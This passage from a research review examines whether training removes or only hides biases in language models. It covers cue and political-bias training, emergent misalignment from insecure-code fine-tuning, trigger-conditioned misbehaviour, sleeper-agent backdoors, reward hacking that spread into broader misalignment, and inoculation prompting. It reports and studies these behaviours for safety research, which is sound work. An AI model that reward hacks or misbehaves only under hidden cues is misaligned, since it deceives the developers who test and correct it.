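A model that always answers correctly gets an average reward of 1.25. One that always rejects the cue gets (1.5 − 0.3) / 2 = 0.6, one that guesses at random gets 0.425, and one that always follows the cue gets 0.25. The cue does not help a model that can identify the correct answer, but an uncertain model still gains by leaning against it, because choosing the cued option gives a higher expected reward only if it is at least 61% likely to be correct. The trained model still leaned slightly towards the bandwagon, so this incentive did not lead to overcorrection during its training.

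Imran and colleagues' own method, rate matching, guards against overcorrection in a different way. They sample many answers to the same question with and without the cue. Let p be the share that choose the cued option when the cue is present, and q the share without it. For each answer to the cued question,

reward = −(p − q) × (t − p)

where t is 1 if the answer is the cued option and 0 otherwise. If p is 0.40 and q is 0.05, choosing the cued option earns −0.21 and avoiding it earns +0.14. If training overshoots and p falls to 0.01, choosing the cued option earns about +0.04. The reward thus pulls the model back to its uncued rate from either side, even if every cue in the data is wrong. Rate matching reduced the trained bias less than Chua and colleagues' method did, but it lowered the average of the untrained biases in both models.

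Training with a balanced cue can still make a model ignore things that it should use. Chua and colleagues found that training lowered their model's accuracy from 52.4% to 45.0% on tasks that require repeating a user's mistakes exactly. General instruction-following did not decline, probably because half of the training examples were ordinary instructions. A full test for overcorrection should therefore include right cues, wrong cues and prompts in which the user's words are part of the task.

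### From the bandwagon to other cues

Wang and colleagues trained only on the bandwagon cue, using 4,637 questions about mathematics, physics, law and chemistry. They tested the models on 432 questions about biology, computer science, economics and health. The untrained cues were appeals to authority, distracting personal details and the order of the options. They emphasise the improvement when a cue was wrong, such as the rise in accuracy from 70.1% to 83.3% with the bandwagon cue.

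Accuracy also rose without any cue, from 77.0% to 84.4%, so some of that gain reflects better answers in general. A more direct measure of a cue's influence is the difference in accuracy between questions on which it favours the right option and questions on which it favours the wrong one. This difference should be zero for a model that ignores the cue. For Qwen3-4B, the published accuracies give these values:

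| Cue | Difference before training | Difference after training |
|---|---|---|
| Bandwagon (trained) | 13.7 points | 8.6 points |
| Authority | 9.4 points | 12.3 points |
| Distraction | 32.9 points | −7.5 points |
| Order of options | 45.5 points | 49.5 points |

By this measure, the order of the options mattered as much as before, which agrees with Wang and colleagues' conclusion that resistance did not transfer to position bias. Authority also mattered as much as before, although they count it among the successes. With so few questions, changes of 3 to 5 points could easily be chance, including the improvement on bandwagon bias.

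The large change for distraction depends on a doubtful starting value. The untrained model's four distraction scores on the test questions are within 0.1 points of its scores on a separate validation set, although the two sets cover different subjects. The scores for the other cues do not match this closely, so the distraction scores for one set may be a copying error. On two other question sets, the untrained model already kept its answer 96% and 91% of the time when a distraction favoured the wrong option, and training added only 0.3 and 4.3 points.

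Other tests provide better evidence that the training transferred to appeals to authority. On HellaSwag, a set of questions about everyday situations, the model kept its answer despite a wrong appeal to authority 51% of the time after training, up from 33%. In Llama 3.2 3B, the same measure rose from 33% to 60%. Both gains are substantial, but the wrong appeals still changed 49% and 40% of the answers, respectively.

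To check for excessive scepticism, Wang and colleagues gave the model appeals to authority that supported the right answer. These raised accuracy by 7.3 points before training and by 12.7 points after it. They infer that the model had learned to verify claims instead of rejecting them. The result is evidence against blanket rejection, but it conflicts with their definition of independence, under which adding a cue should not change the distribution of answers. After training, these cues changed accuracy more than before. The percentages in this test are all multiples of 1/150, which suggests that it used 150 questions. If so, the increase from 7.3 to 12.7 points could be due to chance.

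The version of *Treat Bias as Noise* presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026 lists authority, distraction and verbosity, but not position, as the untrained biases to which the resistance generalised. So in both this experiment and Chua and colleagues', training against a sentence in the prompt did little to reduce a bias that comes from the arrangement of the options. The Transformer architecture may contribute to such a bias, and training a model to disregard a sentence gives it no practice in correcting for that.

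### Political bias in tone and helpfulness

Some biases have no clean prompt to compare against, because every version of the question names one side or the other. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) compare a model's responses to paired topics, such as socialism and capitalism or gun control and Second Amendment rights. They use the term "covert political bias" for cases where a response may look reasonable on its own but contains more caveats or harsher wording than its counterpart.

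They score it in two ways, using another language model as the judge. Sentiment Consistency is higher when the two responses have similar tone and framing. Helpfulness Consistency is the average helpfulness of all the responses, each scored separately. A model could score well on the first by hedging about everything and on the second by enthusiastically arguing whatever the prompt asks for.

Political Consistency Training rewards responses that are both politically balanced and helpful. For an open request such as "Tell me about" a topic, a judge places the response on a five-point scale between a left-leaning and a right-leaning example. The reward is highest at the midpoint and falls on either side, so swapping one slant for the other doesn't increase it. The judge multiplies this reward by a helpfulness score, which is zero for a broken response and low for a noncommittal one.

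Phan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on about 1,000 prompts. Sentiment Consistency rose from 20.9% to 61.5%, and Helpfulness Consistency rose from 51.6% to 95.1%. Helpfulness Consistency is an average, so it does not directly measure the gap between the two sides. But an average of 95.1% limits that gap to about 10 points, whereas 51.6% would have allowed almost any gap. With Sentiment Consistency at 61.5%, many pairs of responses still differed in tone.

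One of the five prompt templates in this test, "Tell me how good X is" and its variants, also appeared in training. That overlap explains little of the gain, since requests to argue a position, which use a different template, improved from 20.2% to 60.5% in tone and from 57.2% to 96.1% in helpfulness. The choice of judge matters somewhat more. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the responses during training, and GPT-5.5 judged them in the main test. When DeepSeek V4 Pro judged the test responses instead, the trained model scored only 45.2% for tone, still higher than any other model in the comparison.

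On a test of paired political requests written by another group, the share of pairs that the model treated alike rose from 82% to 98%. Phan and colleagues also had the model choose between US policy proposals and placed its preferences on an axis derived from those of American politicians. The model moved from −8.1 to −5.0, where Joe Biden was at −9.4 and Donald Trump at +9.7. The training had not involved any policy preferences, so the correction extended beyond tone. But the move towards the centre does not show that the model lost a bias, because the midpoint between two parties need not be the best-supported position on a given issue.

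The method also depends on the examples that define the two ends of the scale. If the left-leaning example is milder than the right-leaning one, the model will learn an off-centre midpoint, and a judge with the same slant will not detect the error. Phan and colleagues audited their examples and found that Gemini 3.1 Pro produced a usable pair for 97.6% of topics, compared with 44.6% for GPT-5.5. They have not tested examples written by people.

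### Stated attitudes and indirect measures

Training can teach a model to write statements rejecting a bias without removing the bias. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to imitate written examples of independent reasoning. In a sample of its responses, 89% contained statements of independence, such as a resolve not to let popular opinion affect its judgment, but only 12% contained any real checking of the answer. In several of their examples, a statement of independence is followed by the wrong option.

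Conversely, a model can stop mentioning a cue that still affects it. Imran and colleagues checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned the cue on questions where the cue had changed the answer. After training with Chua and colleagues' method, both models mentioned the cue less often, for trained and untrained biases alike. The training targets are clean answers that never mention a cue, so training discourages the model from mentioning one. The drop might also arise because the questions compared before and after training differ, and the cues that still work after training might be ones that models rarely mention anyway. This second explanation is less likely because rate matching reduced the untrained biases at least as much without lowering the rate of mentions for any of them.

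Research on racial prejudice found a similar split between what models say and how they behave. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave language models text in African American English or Standard American English and asked for judgments about the writer, without mentioning race. According to Phan and colleagues' summary, the models made racist decisions based on dialect while explicitly disavowing racial bias. Training on human feedback had improved what models said about Black people when asked directly, but the prejudice linked to dialect remained. Hofmann and colleagues had tested the models in a different context from the one developers trained them in, much like testing the tilt illusion with a new surround.

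In *Measuring implicit bias in explicitly unbiased large language models* (2024), Bai and colleagues adapted the Implicit Association Test, which psychologists use to measure associations people may not report. They asked models to match words to names or labels for social groups. Models that rejected stereotypes when asked directly still tended to match the words in stereotyped ways.

It is disputable what such a matching task measures, because a model may treat it as a request to reproduce a stereotype it has learned about, without applying that stereotype when it judges a person. Psychologists have long disputed whether the human version of the task predicts behaviour. The dialect experiments are less open to this objection because the models made decisions about individual writers, such as which job would suit them, although these decisions were hypothetical. Direct questions are not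 a reliable standard either. Röttger and colleagues, cited by Phan and colleagues, found that models' answers to political questionnaires change a great deal with the wording.

More recent models still show political asymmetries of this kind. On Phan and colleagues' test, GPT-5.5 scored 38.0% for consistent tone, Claude Opus 4.7 39.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 40.5%. Newer models are not reliably better. GPT-5.5 improved on GPT-4's 28.1%, but Claude 3 Opus, released in 2024, scored 48.6%, partly because it was so often unhelpful to both sides. Adding Anthropic's published instructions on even-handedness to the prompt raised Claude Opus 4.7's tone score to 50.8% but lowered its helpfulness from 64.3% to 52.4%. The instructions made the model more cautious with everyone, which can hide a difference in treatment without removing its cause.

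Training can also improve an indirect measure. Phan and colleagues asked Qwen3-14B to choose between outcomes that affected different numbers of people from different groups, then calculated how many people from one group it treated as equivalent to one from another. Its valuations of other racial groups typically differed from its valuation of white people by a factor of 38 before Political Consistency Training and 3.3 afterward. For political orientations, the factor fell from 28 to 4.8, and for religions from 2.6 to 1.9. The training prompts did not ask for such comparisons, so a correction limited to political tone would not explain the change. The model may have learned a more general habit of treating paired groups alike, which would help in any test that names the groups. A test like Hofmann and colleagues', in which only the dialect suggests the writer's race, would show whether the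 change extends to groups that the prompt does not name.

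## Language models retrained after learning harmful behaviour

Developers often cannot tell which training examples gave a language model a bias. The source is clearer when researchers teach a model a harmful behaviour themselves and then train it away, as others did with people's reaching movements. The researchers can then put features of the harmful examples into a test prompt and see whether the behaviour returns. Fear can return in a similar way when a rat goes back to the place where it learned to be afraid.

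### How a narrow bad habit spreads

Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples in which a user asked for coding help and got insecure code without being told it was insecure. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. They had discovered emergent misalignment, one of the problems that GRASP addresses.

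*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) tests models with eight open-ended questions, such as how to make money quickly or what the model would do as ruler of the world. Another language model judges whether each answer is misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile to human interests. The paper cites an earlier finding that GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time after training on insecure code, and 65% of the time when the prompts evoked programming. Training on other bad advice can have a similar effect. After OpenAI trained a model to give wrong information about car maintenance, the model gave a misaligned answer to an unrelated request for ways to make money.

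In the talk *Emergent Misalignment*, which has the same title as the paper, Evans suggests that training pushes the model to act maliciously in one area while nothing pushes it to behave well elsewhere. *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* instead proposes that a chatbot is a text predictor that later training keeps under control, and that fine-tuning on insecure code breaks those controls. The source of the harmful answers would then predate the fine-tuning, and further training on good examples could at most rebuild the controls. However, Evans reports that the effect also appears in models that have not yet been trained on human preferences, so the loss of controls from that training cannot be the whole explanation.

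### Correcting the model afterwards

Dubiński and colleagues tested whether ordinary good examples could undo the harmful behaviour. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code with the same settings as Betley and colleagues, and then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 harmless conversations. The users' requests in these conversations came from a public collection, and GPT-4.1 wrote the answers. The researchers repeated each version of the training three times and asked every model each of the eight questions 100 times.

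They asked the questions both on their own and with a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) that told the model to write its answer inside a line of Python code. GPT-4o gives no misaligned answers in the Python format before fine-tuning.

After retraining on 10,000 harmless conversations, the models gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time in the code format. The rate on plain questions was close to zero, but the paper gives three figures for it: a tenth of the code-format rate, 0.1% and 0%. Each condition had 2,400 answers, so 0.41% is about ten answers and a tenth of that is about one. The 0.1% may be one answer out of the 800 from a single model.

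Betley and colleagues used the same recipe and measured rates of 20% and 65% before any correction. Compared with those rates, retraining removed more than 99% of the misaligned answers in both formats. The comparison is rough for the code format, because Betley and colleagues used different prompts to evoke programming. In another of Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o models trained on 90% insecure code and 10% harmless conversations gave misaligned answers 25% of the time in exactly this code format. A fall from 25% to 0.41% would be a 98% reduction. Most of the correction therefore carried over to the code format, even though the harmless conversations used for retraining were ordinary chat.

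Even so, retraining may not have changed the influence of the code format at all. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that insecure code teaches a model a general tendency to misbehave and a further tendency tied to features of code. One way to separate the two is to compare odds, the number of misaligned answers for each acceptable one. If the tendencies combine by multiplying,

odds in the code format = odds on plain questions × effect of the code format

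| | Odds on plain questions | Odds in the code format | Effect of the code format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction (20% and 65%) | 0.25 | 1.86 | 7.4 |
| After correction, if the plain rate is 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.0041 | 4.1 |
| After correction, if the plain rate is 0.04% | 0.0004 | 0.0041 | 10 |

On these figures, retraining cut the odds of a harmful answer to plain questions at least 250-fold, while the code format still raised the odds about as much as before. The rates after retraining are based on so few answers that the format's effect could have weakened or grown considerably. But the rates with and without the code format can both fall almost to zero even if retraining leaves the tendency tied to code unchanged. In that case, if later training revived the general tendency, the code format would make it worse again.

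Dubiński and colleagues found the same pattern with a second set of harmless conversations and in two other models, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1. DeepSeek-V3.1 still gave misaligned answers in the code format after about 43,000 harmless conversations. Other references to programming, such as a note that the user was a Python programmer, also raised the rate of misaligned answers.

Whether 0.41% is a serious rate depends on how many people use the model. In an interview with Qureshi, Evans says that a one-in-a-thousand chance of seriously misaligned behaviour would affect a lot of people if a billion use ChatGPT every month. The rate in this experiment is four times as high, but only for prompts in one unusual format.

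### Safety training that did not reach other tasks

Corrections do not always carry over this well. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied models that had learned to reward hack, or get a high score on a task without doing what it was meant to achieve. Learning to do so also made the models misaligned more broadly. The researchers then gave the models safety training on chat-like prompts, with rewards determined by human preferences.

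According to Dubiński and colleagues, this reduced misaligned behaviour in chat-like tests to zero. In agentic tests, where a model carries out a task through a series of actions, up to 70% of the earlier misalignment remained. That figure is the worst result from several tests, but it is far more than the 1% or 2% that remained in GPT-4o's code format.

Several differences could explain the gap. Agentic tasks have little in common with chat, whereas answering a question inside a line of code is still a form of question answering. MacDiarmid and colleagues' models had also learned the bad behaviour through reinforcement learning rather than from written examples. Under the linear account, the safety training may have contained too little that resembled agentic work.

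### A replication attempt with Qwen

An experimenter tried to repeat the retraining experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller model. Training on insecure code did not make this model broadly misaligned, so the experimenter started from a version trained on bad medical advice and retrained it on 10,000 of the same harmless conversations. Prompts with a medical theme should then have brought out the misaligned behaviour, but they reduced it.

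A control model trained only on the harmless conversations gave misaligned answers more often than the retrained model (4.7% against 3.3%). Its rate depended on a default sentence naming the model and its maker, which Qwen's software had added to every training example. On a larger set of 26 questions, the control model gave misaligned answers 5.0% of the time with the sentence and 2.1% without it. The original Qwen gave none in either case. Two more training runs had similar results.

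The effect was small and came almost entirely from 18 questions that the experimenter had written. On the original eight questions, the sentence made practically no difference. It also made the control model's answers less coherent, so the judge discarded more of them.

Harmless-looking training can apparently produce some misbehaviour by itself and tie it to an incidental feature of the prompts. Some of the 0.41% in GPT-4o could have come from the harmless conversations rather than from the insecure code. To estimate how much of the original behaviour survived, researchers should compare the corrected model with one trained on the harmless conversations alone, as well as with untouched GPT-4o.

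### Good and bad examples in one dataset

In other experiments, Dubiński and colleagues trained models on a mix of good and bad examples from the start. A model trained this way may never learn to misbehave in general. If it misbehaves only when a prompt contains a cue, it may have learned the behaviour only for such prompts, so the result does not show how much of a general bad behaviour would remain after later retraining.

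In one dataset of recipes, every fish or seafood recipe contained something poisonous, and every other recipe was safe. The researchers then asked the trained models the eight standard questions and a version of each that referred to fish or the sea. GPT-4o models trained on data in which 20% of the recipes were poisonous gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. They gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time when the user wanted to make money quickly in the maritime industry, and 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

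In this dataset, fish predicted poison perfectly, so a model could fit every example by learning to be harmful only when fish came up. Becoming harmful in general would have fit the harmless examples worse. The harmful behaviour was less clearly limited to fish in GPT-4.1. The main text reports no misaligned answers to plain questions in any mixture, but the appendix reports some from GPT-4.1 even with only 10% poisonous recipes.

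The second dataset combined insecure code with harmless conversations, so good and bad examples differed in format as well as in subject.

| Model | Plain questions, any mixture up to 90% insecure code | Code format, 20% insecure code | Code format, 90% insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 31.2% | 43.3% |

When harmless conversations made up 10% of the training data, the models looked almost normal on plain questions. This fits Evans's explanation, because the conversations train the models to behave well outside programming, which the insecure code did not. When questions were put in the code format, GPT-4o misbehaved nearly as much after training on 20% insecure code as on 90%, and models still misbehaved when only 5% of the examples contained insecure code. For some questions in this format, the rate of misbehaviour peaked at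 an intermediate share of insecure code and then fell.

In GPT-4o trained on a mixture containing 20% insecure code, the code format multiplied the odds of a misaligned answer by at least 70, compared with roughly 4 to 10 in the retrained models. The order of training may explain the difference. In a mixture, each new piece of insecure code strengthens the link between code and misbehaviour again. Once a model trains only on harmless conversations, nothing maintains that link, and changes to weights that code and conversation share can weaken the misbehaviour in both.

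A model can learn a conditional behaviour without good examples for contrast. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports training three models with 8 to 14 billion weights only on harmful examples, all of which contained a cue. The models gave misaligned answers 12.2% to 22.8% of the time with the cue, about the same as the baseline rates of 9.5% to 23.5%, and at most 1.0% of the time without it. Rephrased cues also triggered misaligned answers, so the models had responded to the meaning and not just to particular words.

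Conditional behaviour may also be harder to train away. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), which Dubiński and colleagues cite, Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained models to misbehave when a trigger appeared. In some cases, the behaviour survived further fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that cause failures and train the model on them. If corrective training never includes the trigger, the model makes few errors it can learn from, just as an image classifier trained to respond to a planted pattern makes few errors on clean fine-tuning data.

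### Inoculation prompting

Developers sometimes have to train a model on data that contains bad behaviour they cannot filter out. With inoculation prompting, they add an instruction to those examples, requesting the behaviour or presenting it as acceptable. The model can then fit the examples by following the instruction, so training is less likely to change how it behaves in general. The developers leave the instruction out after training.

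MacDiarmid and colleagues found that reward hacking led to 75% to 90% less emergent misalignment when the training prompt told the model that hacking was acceptable. They reported that Anthropic had begun to use this method in training its Claude models. Betley and colleagues had earlier found that models trained to write insecure code showed no broad misalignment if users in the training examples asked for the code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class on security.

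Dubiński and colleagues repeated this teaching experiment with GPT-4.1 and again found almost no misaligned answers to plain questions. When they framed the questions as material for a class, the rate rose to 7.1%. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero under the same framing, so the framing alone did not cause the misaligned answers. GPT-4o hardly showed the effect, at 0.3%.

They then tried a fixed inoculation prompt that told GPT-4.1 to be malicious while it trained on insecure code. The resulting models behaved well with no system prompt, but under some instructions up to 31% of their answers were misaligned. Even benign instructions, such as instructions to be honest and direct, could cause misaligned answers. Neither untouched GPT-4.1 nor a version trained on secure code reacted to those instructions this way.

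In another experiment, researchers trained models on 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography and 3,000 ordinary examples. The 90 questions all asked for an unusual answer format, and in that format a model trained without inoculation claimed to be Hitler 31% of the time. Adding an inoculation prompt about role-play during training almost eliminated this in nine out of ten runs, and the researchers left the tenth out of their analysis. But when they used the same prompt during testing, the models claimed to be Hitler nearly every time. Instructions with the opposite meaning also often brought the persona back.

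Inoculation probably doesn't account for all of this. One of the effective cues, a harmless request to be funny when role-playing, also raised the rate from 31% to 69% in models trained without inoculation. With a different inoculation prompt, only the prompt itself and close paraphrases brought the persona back. The behaviour therefore seems to depend much more on the prompt's wording for some inoculation prompts than for others.

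### Training on a model's own answers and reasoning

In MacDiarmid and colleagues' reinforcement learning, the models learned from their own answers (on-policy training) and reasoned in writing before answering. Dubiński and colleagues wanted to know whether these two differences explained why inoculation had worked better there.

The researchers trained models to answer trivia questions with obvious falsehoods, using an inoculation prompt that asked for false answers. In the on-policy version, they trained the model on falsehoods it had written when given that prompt. The model would have had almost nothing to learn from its own typical answers, so they removed every answer containing a word that began with "a". The table gives the rates of misaligned answers when they used the inoculation prompt again during testing.

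| Model trained | Source of the false answers | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Qwen3-32B | 21.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | Its own | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Qwen3-32B, written without reasoning | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Qwen3-32B, written with reasoning that the researchers then deleted | 6.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Qwen3-32B, with the reasoning included | 3.1% |

On-policy training roughly halved the rate of misbehaviour in GPT-4.1, and the model no longer misbehaved under similar or opposite prompts. It also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 substantially, but not Qwen3-32B.

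Dubiński and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps because it gives a reason for the false answer, such as the user wanting one. The table only partly supports this, since most of the fall in DeepSeek-V3.1, from 18.4% to 6.3%, occurred without any reasoning in the training data. The empty markers left where the reasoning had been may have contributed to this, or Qwen3-32B may have written different answers after reasoning. Including the reasoning accounts for the remaining fall from 6.3% to 3.1%.

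### Whether changed prompts explain the benefit

Inoculation changes the prompts between training and testing, which complicates any measure of its success. A low rate of bad behaviour without the inoculation prompt could mean that the model learned less of the behaviour, or that it learned the behaviour fully but tied it to that prompt. Dubiński and colleagues cite concurrent work that makes this objection, and their own results with the Hitler persona fit the second explanation well.

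The objection has some experimental support. Researchers added an irrelevant sentence, such as a fact about a planet, to every training prompt. In several tasks, the model then showed less of the trained behaviour when the sentence was missing, although the sentence had never asked for that behaviour. When they varied the wording of an inoculation prompt during training, the good behaviour they wanted to keep came back more strongly, but in most tasks so did the bad behaviour. The effects varied greatly in size between tasks, and in one task irrelevant sentences made the trained behaviour spread more. Each result came from a single training run.

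Dubiński and colleagues also describe a small experiment by Bejjani (2026), who fine-tuned a model with 1 billion weights on risky financial advice. The inoculation prompts that best prevented misalignment in ordinary use also triggered it most strongly when he used them again. One would expect this close match if the prompt had mainly determined where the behaviour appears.

The same caution applies to the 75% to 90% reduction in misalignment that MacDiarmid and colleagues found, because they tested without the inoculation prompt. Their method may have prevented some of the misalignment and made the rest depend on the prompt. They also tried an offline version, in which they rewrote the prompts of finished episodes and fine-tuned on the result. Misalignment still appeared, especially in agentic tests.

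In the retraining experiment, the plain questions look like the harmless conversations and nothing like the requests for code, so a near-zero rate of harmful behaviour on them is weak evidence that retraining removed the behaviour.

### Harmful behaviour from acceptable examples

Filtering out harmful training examples does not fully solve the problem, because behaviour that is acceptable in one setting can be harmful in another. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models with 3 to 8 billion weights on acceptable examples, then tested them on questions where the same behaviour would be harmful. For example, a model that had learned to recommend sharing research data might also recommend sharing the private data of an app's users.

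| Training examples | Test questions | Misaligned before | Misaligned after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting farm animals by sex | Equal treatment of men and women | 0.6–3.4% | 29.2–51.1% |
| Sharing research data and open-source code | Privacy of personal data | 0.2–2.4% | 11.9–31.2% |
| Descriptions of risky acts, such as animals leaping from cliffs | People's physical safety | 6.3–25.8% | 17.0–31.4% |

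The models' behaviour barely changed on general tests, including the eight questions from the work on emergent misalignment. The researchers had designed the table's test questions to resemble the training examples, so the table shows what can happen but not how often it happens in practice. They also found a smaller-scale case in Dolly, a widely used collection of instructions, where training on 391 examples that involved choosing between options made models less fair to social groups than training on 391 random examples did.

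Bakman and colleagues tried to prevent the effect by adding good examples. General safety data did not reliably help on the privacy task, even when it outnumbered the original examples four to one. About 50 examples of good answers to privacy questions returned the rate to its level before fine-tuning. These examples came from the same set as the test questions, so the result may not extend to other kinds of privacy questions.

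The proposed explanation for the effect is similar to the linear account. Fine-tuning applies the same weight change to every prompt, so prompts with similar internal representations are affected in similar ways. In the models, the training and test questions had similar representations, and fine-tuning shifted these in similar directions.

To test this explanation, the researchers made the representations of the training questions less like those of the test questions during fine-tuning. Misaligned answers became much rarer in most cases, but the models also learned the training examples less well, which could explain part of the improvement. Their average prediction error fell from 3.99 to 1.32, compared with a fall to 0.94 in ordinary fine-tuning.

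Retraining GPT-4o on ordinary conversations removed nearly all its misbehaviour, whereas general safety data failed in Bakman and colleagues' experiments. One possible reason is that they mixed the safety data with examples that continued to teach the unwanted behaviour. The two kinds of misalignment may also differ inside the network. In emergent misalignment, different harmful datasets produce similar internal changes, according to earlier work that they cite, but the changes behind their three examples were nearly at right angles. If many harmful behaviours share one internal change, a general correction could reduce them all, whereas separate changes would each need their own correction.

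### Evidence from newer models

So far, newer models have not been less prone to these effects. Evans reports that emergent misalignment is stronger in GPT-4.1 than in older OpenAI models. Dubiński and colleagues also found that mixtures with insecure code and the teaching examples affected GPT-4.1 more than GPT-4o. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and both are now well behind the strongest systems.

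None of the retraining experiments described here used a current flagship model. Bakman and colleagues used two GPT-5.6 models, but only to write examples and judge answers. Outside researchers can rarely run such tests on closed models without the developer's help. Dubiński and colleagues needed special access from the developer to fine-tune GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 without safety filters.

MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiments most closely resemble how developers train commercial models. Dubiński and colleagues also cite work by Murray and colleagues (2026), who found unintended behaviours in frontier models and traced them to accidental links between format and content in the training data. That work did not examine emergent misalignment, but a model would need such links to learn to behave harmfully only when certain cues are present. A developer who doesn't know which examples were harmful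 would also have trouble guessing which cues to test.

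## Which tests can tell removal from suppression

A developer who cannot guess which cue brings a bias back can still test for the bias in other ways. Researchers have used five kinds of test on people, animals and neural networks. Each can miss a bias that is still present, and some can indicate that a bias remains when it is gone.

### Five tests compared

| Test | Result that points to suppression | What the opposite result shows | What could mislead |
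|---|---|---|---|
| New configurations | The bias persists on them | The correction reaches these inputs | The new input may cause an error for a different reason; a general rule can pass |
| Mirrored inputs that reverse the bias | The error grows (a fixed shift) or stays the same (a correction tied to the trained input) | The learner has not just learned a fixed shift | A rule that follows the surround can pass; unsigned errors hide a reversal |
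| Retest after a delay or in the old context | The bias comes back | The correction lasts under the conditions tested | The learner may have acquired the bias again; the test may lack the right cue |
| Speed of relearning | The bias returns faster than a matched learner acquires it | Relearning gives no sign of a stored bias | General ability speeds up relearning; competing memories slow it down |
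| Internal activity | A trace of the bias remains and affects behaviour | The method used found no trace | The learner may not use the trace; another method might find one |

A failed test is more conclusive than a passed one, because a bias that reliably persists on even one input has not been removed.

The experimenter has to measure the bias on the new inputs both before and after training. Otherwise, a low error afterwards could mean that those inputs never caused the bias. Training on the new inputs afterwards can also show how much was left to correct. *Sharpening coarse-to-fine stereo vision by perceptual learning* used this second round of training to study sensitivity to depth. After people practiced with one pattern, their gain on a pattern at right angles to it was on average 0.67 of their gain on the trained one. Thirteen sessions of practice with the second pattern then improved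 their performance on it by another 29% (p = .026), so a good deal of learning had not carried over.

People keep learning and forgetting between tests, but a stored network stays the same until someone changes its weights. To imitate the effect of a delay, a developer could fine-tune the network on something unrelated and then test it again.

People can also learn from taking a test. To check for this, *Learning predictive statistics from temporal sequences* gave 11 people the same tests twice without any training in between, and their performance did not change reliably (p = .74). Without such a group, an experimenter may credit training with an improvement that came from taking the first test.

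### A ratio for how far a correction carries over

A transfer ratio compares the fall in bias on untrained inputs with the fall on trained ones:

proportional fall = (bias before − bias after) / bias before

transfer ratio = proportional fall on untrained inputs / proportional fall on trained inputs

Suppose practice reduces the bias from 4 degrees to 1 on the trained figure, and from 3 degrees to 2.1 on a new one. These are reductions of 75% and 30%, so the ratio is 30/75, or 0.4. The ratio would be 0 if none of the correction had carried over and 1 if all of it had. It is negative when practice increases the bias on the new figure. For example, if the new figure is a mirror image and its bias grows from −3 to −6 degrees, the reduction is −100% and the ratio is −1.33.

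A ratio of 1 does not mean the bias is gone. If both biases fall by half, the ratio is 1 and half of each remains.

Perceptual learning researchers use similar ratios for gains in sensitivity but calculate them differently. *Occipital and parietal non-invasive brain stimulation enhances perceptual learning and transfer* divides the raw changes, which would give 0.9 / 3 = 0.3 in the invented case. Proportional changes are fairer when the two starting biases differ, but they become unreliable when a starting bias is small, because they are calculated by dividing by it.

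In every row of the next table, the true ratio is 0.4 and the trained bias falls by exactly 75%. The only errors are in the two measurements of the untrained bias, which are off by 0.3 degrees in opposite directions.

| True bias on the new figure | Measured before | Measured after | Calculated ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls from 3.0° to 2.1° | 3.3° | 1.8° | 0.61 |
| Falls from 3.0° to 2.1° | 2.7° | 2.4° | 0.15 |
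| Falls from 0.5° to 0.35° | 0.8° | 0.05° | 1.25 |
| Falls from 0.5° to 0.35° | 0.2° | 0.65° | −3.00 |

The ratio is imprecise even when the starting bias is large, but it still indicates partial transfer. If the starting bias were small, the same errors could make the transfer look complete or strongly reversed.

A floor effect distorts the ratio even without such errors. Suppose the experimenter averages unsigned errors, and scatter keeps this average from falling below 1 degree. Training removes the bias completely from both figures, and the measured error falls from 4 degrees to 1 on the trained figure and from 1.5 to 1 on the new one. The error has fallen by 75% and 33%, so the ratio is 0.44 even though both biases are gone.

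The ratio also becomes unstable when training has had little effect on the trained inputs. In *Effect of facial emotion recognition learning transfers across emotions*, Bi, Luo and colleagues (2024) trained people for eight days to find a happy or sad face among neutral ones. When the faces appeared for 50 milliseconds, errors fell by only 6.38%, and the researchers decided not to calculate a transfer index. In another experiment, one index was 178%, but it compared improvement on faces shown for 950 milliseconds with improvement during training, when the faces appeared for 350 milliseconds. An index can therefore exceed 100% because the test is easier than the training.

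Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, explains how to put a margin of error on the ratio of the fall in bias on untrained inputs to the fall on trained inputs. For each candidate ratio, the researcher multiplies the fall on trained inputs by the candidate, subtracts the result from the fall on untrained inputs and checks whether the difference could be zero. The candidates that pass form the range of plausible ratios. If the fall on trained inputs does not differ reliably from zero, the range has no upper or lower limit. Franz notes that a method that always gives a finite range can miss the true ratio far more often than its stated confidence level implies. Averaging each person's ratio is also risky, because someone who barely improved on the trained input can have an enormous ratio.

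The choice of baseline affects the result for language models too. In Chua and colleagues' experiment with suggested answers, the ratio for the untrained biases is 0.43 measured against the model before training, but 0.36 against their control model.

### Why two significance tests do not establish specificity

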